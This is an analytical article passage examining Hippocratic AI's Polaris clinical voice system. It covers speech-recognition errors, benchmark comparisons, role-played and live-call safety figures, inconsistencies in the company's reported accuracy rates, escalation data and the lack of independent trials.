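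The specialists probably prevent most of the primary model's medication errors, but the figure of one in 310 is much less certain and may be too favourable.

### Errors that start with speech

The specialists receive only the text, so they don't affect speech recognition errors, which stay at 7.3%. This fits one of Mukherjee's main claims, that many apparent reasoning errors "are really input errors". If the software had written "10 mg" when the patient taking doxylamine said "100 mg", every model that checked the dose would have classified it as safe.

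Polaris tries to catch such mistakes by asking about anything that seems unlikely, such as an implausible dose. It also takes a tenth of a second to recheck one-word answers, because "no" can sound like "now" and "five" like "fine".

Polaris 4's speech software also uses the patient's record to work out what they probably said. This helps with drug names and addresses, but it could hide the discrepancies that the specialists look for. If a patient names the wrong drug and it sounds like the right one, the software might "correct" it. The same could happen with a wrong date of birth during an identity check. The authors don't report a test of this risk.

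It is also hard to tell how much the new speech software contributed. Mukherjee and colleagues compare it with a commercial product on five measures, including single-word errors, which fall from 2.4% to 0.2%. All ten figures match those Hippocratic AI had already published in March 2025 for the improvement from Polaris 2.0 to 3.0. But according to Mukherjee, Polaris 3.0 still used off-the-shelf speech recognition. The gains may be real, but they seem to predate the software that Mukherjee and colleagues credit for them.

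Mishearing still seems to have been fairly common in 2026. Pennic reports that in tests on 2,778 live calls, Polaris 6 Ultra reduced misheard medications or symptoms from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls. Even the lower rate is 20 times the 0.01% medication error rate reported for Polaris 4. The two rates measure different things, since Polaris can correct a mishearing by asking again before it gives advice. But reviewers who worked only from transcripts could miss a misheard dose, because the advice would match the transcript. Mukherjee and colleagues mention transcripts in their review process but do not say whether reviewers listened to the recordings.

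### Comparisons with general models

In the 2024 tests, Polaris recognised 82% of over-the-counter overdoses, against 38% for GPT-4. It also scored higher at spotting over-the-counter drugs that a patient's condition ruled out, 89% to 56%. GPT-4 scored slightly higher at checking whether patients took their medicines as prescribed, 97% to 94%.

GPT-4 worked on each problem without any specialist models to help it. Its replies in the prescription test show that it had been given the correct dose. In the overdose test, Polaris could look up the dose limit, while GPT-4 apparently had to remember it. The overdose result is therefore good evidence for adding a drug table and a dose checker, but weak evidence that Polaris's models were better than GPT-4. Access to information does not explain the gap on hospital policies, where GPT-4 had all the necessary facts in its prompt but scored 36%, against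 86% for Polaris.

For Polaris 2.0, Mukherjee added GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B to the comparison. A language model played the patient, and nurses graded the answers. Mukherjee reported a 74% improvement over models in the 405-billion-parameter class across 11 medical tasks.

GPT-4o was nearly two years old by the time of the 2026 paper, but it was chosen because developers of voice software still used it widely. That makes it a fair stand-in for what a hospital might otherwise have bought, but a poor guide to what the best general models could do.

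Hippocratic AI compared Polaris 5.0 with newer models, including fast ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT 5.4 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and models that process speech directly. In its AWS Marketplace listing, the company claims that Polaris outperformed the leading models that are fast enough for voice calls across more than 50 benchmarks. Tests averaged about 160 examples per task, although the safety tests were larger. Even a perfect score on 160 examples would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

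Hippocratic AI did not score the strongest reasoning models, such as GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on the voice tasks because they were too slow for a live call. Their slowness is a good reason not to use them as the primary model, but it matters less for checks that run in the background, where the company itself uses slower models.

Hippocratic AI (2026) announced Polaris 6 Ultra on 2 November. According to Pennic, the company reported an 11-point lead over general frontier models on its own healthcare benchmark. Pennic does not name those models. The lead would mean much more if the comparison included the slower reasoning models that the company had left out of its voice tests for Polaris 5.0.

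## What the safety figures show

Hippocratic AI cited exam scores at its launch, but by 2026 Mukherjee was arguing that such scores cannot show whether a patient call is safe. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a benchmark question as written, self-contained and having one right answer. A live call is spoken, often noisy and spread over many turns, and it usually leads to an action such as a booking or a transfer. Some failures can't appear in an exam, such as a misheard dose or an appointment that the software falsely confirmed. Mukherjee and colleagues would rather measure "safe completion", meaning that the patient understood, the task got done and the system was open about anything it was unsure of.

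Outside research supports them on this. According to Harvard Medical School, a team led by researchers at Harvard and Stanford tested four LLMs, and all of them did well on exam-style questions but worse when the tests were closer to real conversations with patients.

The same argument applies to the company's own evidence, much of which comes from role-played calls. These calls test the whole system over the telephone, which is a big improvement on an exam. But a nurse playing a patient can pronounce the drug's name and knows which symptoms matter, unlike many real patients.

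### The 2024 role-played calls

For *Polaris*, the company recruited more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians, all licensed in the US. Each received a patient's background and a scenario, played the patient in a series of calls, and then filled in a survey. They knew the caller was an AI system. The analysis covers about 3,475 conversations.

For comparison, the company randomly chose 60 of the nurses to take calls from human nurses as well. The human callers had the same patient information and objectives as Polaris. Only nurses, not physicians, rated these calls.

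| Advice in the call | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 81.16% | 96.94% | 96.20% |
| Incorrect, no harm | 14.72% | 1.74% | 2.19% |
| Possible minor harm | 4.12% | 1.28% | 1.46% |
| Possible severe harm | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| Possible death | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Chance alone would very rarely produce the gap of almost 16 points in the first row, even if each of the 60 nurses had rated only one human call. The gap could still partly reflect how the test was set up, because Polaris's specialist models could look up dose limits and normal lab ranges, and the authors don't say whether the human nurses could do the same.

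The severe-harm row is much weaker evidence. The percentages for Polaris probably represent one call rated as severe by a nurse and one by a physician. The paper doesn't give the number of calls with human nurses, but a few hundred would most likely contain no severe error even if those nurses made such errors as often as Polaris did.

The same raters judged the human nurses effective in the role 87.34% of the time, against 85.66% for Polaris, and were more willing to take another call from them (92.25% to 88.97%). Polaris scored higher on bedside manner, 86.32% to 82.67%, but only because of one question, about whether the caller got to know the patient as a person. On the other three questions, the human nurses averaged about 91% and Polaris about 89%. Apart from accuracy, Polaris's clearest advantage was in patient education, where it led by almost ten points.

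One survey question listed under education also bears on safety. Nurses agreed that the caller had covered every critical item in 89.86% of Polaris calls and 86.04% of human calls, so they thought Polaris had left out something critical in about one call in ten. The safety question covered only the advice the caller gave, so a call that omitted a necessary warning could still count as "nothing incorrect".

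The company also dropped testers whose first conversations lasted under twenty turns, or about four minutes. This would remove people who weren't taking the task seriously, but also anyone who gave up because the call was going badly. Excluding the second group would make the results look better than they should. Every author worked at Hippocratic AI, and the company's clinical team reviewed the calls that testers flagged.

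### The RWE-LLM validation

The company's largest body of test calls comes from what it calls Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models, or RWE-LLM. Mukherjee and colleagues put it at 306,965 interactions with 6,527 US clinicians, of whom 6,294 were nurses. There were three tiers of review:

1. A clinician talked with the system and flagged anything that seemed unsafe.
2. The company's own nurses checked each flag and decided how serious the error was.
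3. Physicians settled the complex cases.

Company sources give different figures for the final result. The original paper, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, reports 99.38% correct advice for Polaris 3.0, the last version it covers. Bhimani (2025) gives the same figure in the company's summary, *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the original paper for a figure of 99.58%, but their own table of versions lists Polaris 3.0 at 99.38%.

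Their other counts differ too. The original has 6,234 clinicians, about 300 fewer, but 265 physicians instead of 233, and slightly more calls. Because the number of nurses rose while the numbers of physicians and calls fell, the change looks like a recount of the same testing, perhaps for a revised manuscript. It would lower the error rate by about a third, from 0.62% of calls to 0.42%. Without an explanation for the change, the original's 99.38% is the better figure to use.

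Both figures depend on what the first clinician noticed. The later tiers could confirm, dismiss or regrade a flag, but an error that nobody flagged would apparently count as correct advice. A nurse playing a patient may well miss a wrong dose limit for an unfamiliar drug, so the true error rate is probably somewhat higher.

The RWE-LLM calls were also test calls, despite the name. Shah said so in Hippocratic AI's March 2025 release, which describes the company "hiring" the clinicians to make them. But Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* calls them "real patient calls", and a 2025 review, *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications*, describes RWE-LLM as validation "in live environments".

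#### Two records for Polaris 1.0

The original RWE-LLM paper gives Polaris 1.0 a score of 96.79%, with possible minor harm in 1.32% of calls and severe harm in 0.06%. These numbers almost certainly come from the 2024 study. The physicians' percentages in that study are consistent with 684 or 685 physician ratings, about a fifth of the total. Pooling the nurses' and physicians' ratings in that proportion gives exactly these three figures.

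In 2026 Mukherjee and colleagues instead gave Polaris 1.0 a score of 93.23%, with possible severe harm in 0.32% of calls and a risk of death in 0.06%. The 2024 paper had reported no advice that risked death, and the 2026 paper doesn't explain the change. The confidence intervals published in 2026 for an early version imply about 13,000 calls, nearly four times as many as in 2024, so the new figure may include calls that the 2024 analysis left out. If so, the company's first paper made the system look safer than it was. The lower starting point also makes the later improvement look larger.

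Hippocratic AI also gave two different accuracy figures for Polaris 2.0, though the gap was smaller. In November 2024 it announced that the system answered 99.02% of questions correctly, and four months later it reported an accuracy of 98.75%. The first figure may be a percentage of questions and the second a percentage of calls.

#### What zero severe harms can show

According to the newer account, reviewers found no advice in the final version that risked severe harm. How reassuring this is depends on how many calls they reviewed. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no cases in *n* calls therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 3/*n*.

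The paper doesn't give the number of test calls for the final version, but its interval of 99.53% to 99.63% implies roughly 64,000. The upper limit is then 3/64,000, or about one call in 21,000. At that rate, up to about 470 of every 10 million calls could include advice that risked severe harm. The real number could be far lower, or zero. But the limit assumes that the reviewers caught every such error and that live calls are no riskier than the tests, and both assumptions favour the company.

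### 99.9% on live calls

For Polaris 4, the company moved from test calls to live ones. Mukherjee and colleagues claim correct advice in 99.9% of "all connected calls", and no errors that could cause even minor harm. This is how they compare the versions:

| Advice in the call | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
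| Incorrect, no harm | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Possible minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
| Possible severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Possible death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last column is identical to the 2024 ratings of human nurses, so the authors are comparing Polaris on live calls in 2025 with a small group of nurses on simulated calls at least a year and a half earlier. On this basis they describe Polaris 4 as "surpassing" average human clinicians on equivalent tasks. Mukherjee's launch post for Polaris 4 has the heading "We Are Clinically Safer Than Average Human Clinician Doing the Same Tasks".

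The 2024 scenarios gave callers plenty of medical topics to discuss, and the company left out testers whose calls were short, whereas many live calls are about bookings and opening hours, and some patients hang up early. A call without medical advice can't contain wrong medical advice, so counting all connected calls raises the score. To support the claim, the company would need human staff to make a random share of the same live calls, and reviewers who didn't know whether a human or the AI had made each call.

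According to the paper, US nurses and physicians assessed the calls, but it doesn't give the number they checked or explain how those calls were chosen. Clinicians are very unlikely to have reviewed all of the more than 10 million calls it mentions. Automated raters score every call, mainly for things like tone, coherence and adherence to policy.

The paper's audit of form-filling is much better documented. The company drew a random 2.5% of live calls, and human experts rechecked every field. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected at least one field in 0.58% and 0.44% of those calls, roughly five times the rate of clinical errors. A wrong answer on a health risk form can also affect a patient's care, though it wouldn't necessarily count against the 99.9% figure.

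Even if the headline error rate of 0.1% is accurate, 10,000 of the 10 million calls included incorrect advice. Reviewers rated the errors they found as harmless, but if they were wrong about one in a hundred, 100 patients would have received potentially harmful advice. The company could reply that human callers with the 2024 error rate would have made mistakes in nearly 1.9 million of those calls, which would be a strong answer if the human baseline were fair.

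Hippocratic AI's home page in November 2026, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, gives Polaris 6.0 the same 99.90% score, this time alongside a count of 775,000 test calls.

### Fewer escalations

Polaris's escalation rate fell by more than three-quarters in the summer of 2025. Transfers during the call fell from 1.22% to 0.26%, and the other escalations were calls flagged for staff to review within 24 hours. Mukherjee takes the low rate as a sign of accuracy, saying the system now escalates only when a patient "truly needs" a clinician. Fewer needless transfers would be a benefit, because nurses who get too many false alarms may take later alarms less seriously. However, the rate would also fall if the system missed more emergencies.

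The accompanying fall in escalation errors favours Mukherjee's reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the escalation and error rates both cover all connected calls, and a needless transfer counts as an error, then out of 100,000 calls the older system escalated 3,400 and made at most 320 errors, so at least 3,080 patients needed a human. The newer one escalated 770 and made 70 errors, so at most 840 did. The share of patients who needed a human would have fallen by almost three-quarters in two months.

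That could happen if the company had taken on a lot of booking calls in the meantime, in which case the lower escalation rate would be weak evidence about the software. Or the error rate may cover only missed escalations. Most of the drop would then come from fewer needless transfers, as Mukherjee says, provided that reviewers were looking for misses among the calls that Polaris didn't escalate. Mukherjee and colleagues don't break the errors down into misses and false alarms, or the escalations down by type of call.

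Both breakdowns would help, but the most useful data would come from calls that were never escalated. Clinicians could listen to a random sample without knowing whether the system had escalated them. By the same 3/*n* rule, finding no missed escalations in 3,000 such calls would put the miss rate below 0.1%. The company could also ask its hospital customers how many patients went to an emergency department within a few days of a call.

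Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an independent study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI. Medical Economics reported that the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the cases that three physicians agreed were emergencies. The result doesn't show how Polaris would perform, because ChatGPT Health is a different system with a different job. But the researchers could count missed emergencies directly because the physicians had decided which cases were emergencies.

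### Independent evidence and "zero" harm

No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of Polaris. The company ran the 2024 study and RWE-LLM, hired the clinicians, wrote the papers and supplied all the figures for live calls. It has disclosed far more than the exam percentages it published at launch, including some unflattering results such as the lower score for Polaris 1.0, but outsiders cannot recheck the calls.

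There also appears to be no randomised trial that measures patients' health. Most of the research Hippocratic AI lists is about whether patients engage with the calls and what the calls reveal. In one of the stronger studies, by Bhimani, Mukherjee and others, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to take a bowel cancer screening test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. This is encouraging because Spanish-speaking patients have historically had lower screening rates. But the AI called both groups, so the study can't show whether it did better than a human caller, and agreeing to a test is several steps away from finding a cancer early.

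Another study, of 4,415 calls to older adults with chronic conditions, found that conversations were longer when the agent recalled more from earlier calls, but patients were no more satisfied. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris Safety Constellation Architecture* lists both studies alongside the safety papers, although neither measured safety.

A trial would not be hard to design. Hospitals could randomly assign discharged patients to AI calls, staff calls or their usual follow-up, then compare medication errors, emergency visits and readmissions. In *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025) are optimistic about the technology but say its success depends on "rigorous validation". Hippocratic AI says more than 200 million live interactions "confirm that field performance matches simulated safety testing", but it publishes no data that would let readers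 compare the two.

Hippocratic AI makes its boldest safety claim on its home page, where it reports zero "Incidents of harm since inception". The page also lists 323 million patient interactions and more than 31,000 patients "escalated appropriately" to nurses. An interaction seems to be a much smaller unit than a call, since the 2026 paper reports 115 million interactions but only "more than 10 million" calls. The escalation count is also puzzling, because 10 million calls would produce 77,000 escalations at the August 2025 rate. The 31,000 may include only immediate transfers.

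There seems to be no public report of a patient harmed by one of the calls, which is some evidence of safety given how many there have been. Shah has also described delaying a product launch while his team tested its safety, according to NEJM AI. But the company does not say on the page what counts as an incident of harm or how it looks for one. Most of its calls are short, and many patients never hear from it again. If someone took the wrong dose on Polaris's advice and fell ill two days later, the company would learn of it only if the patient or a doctor linked the illness to the call and reported it.
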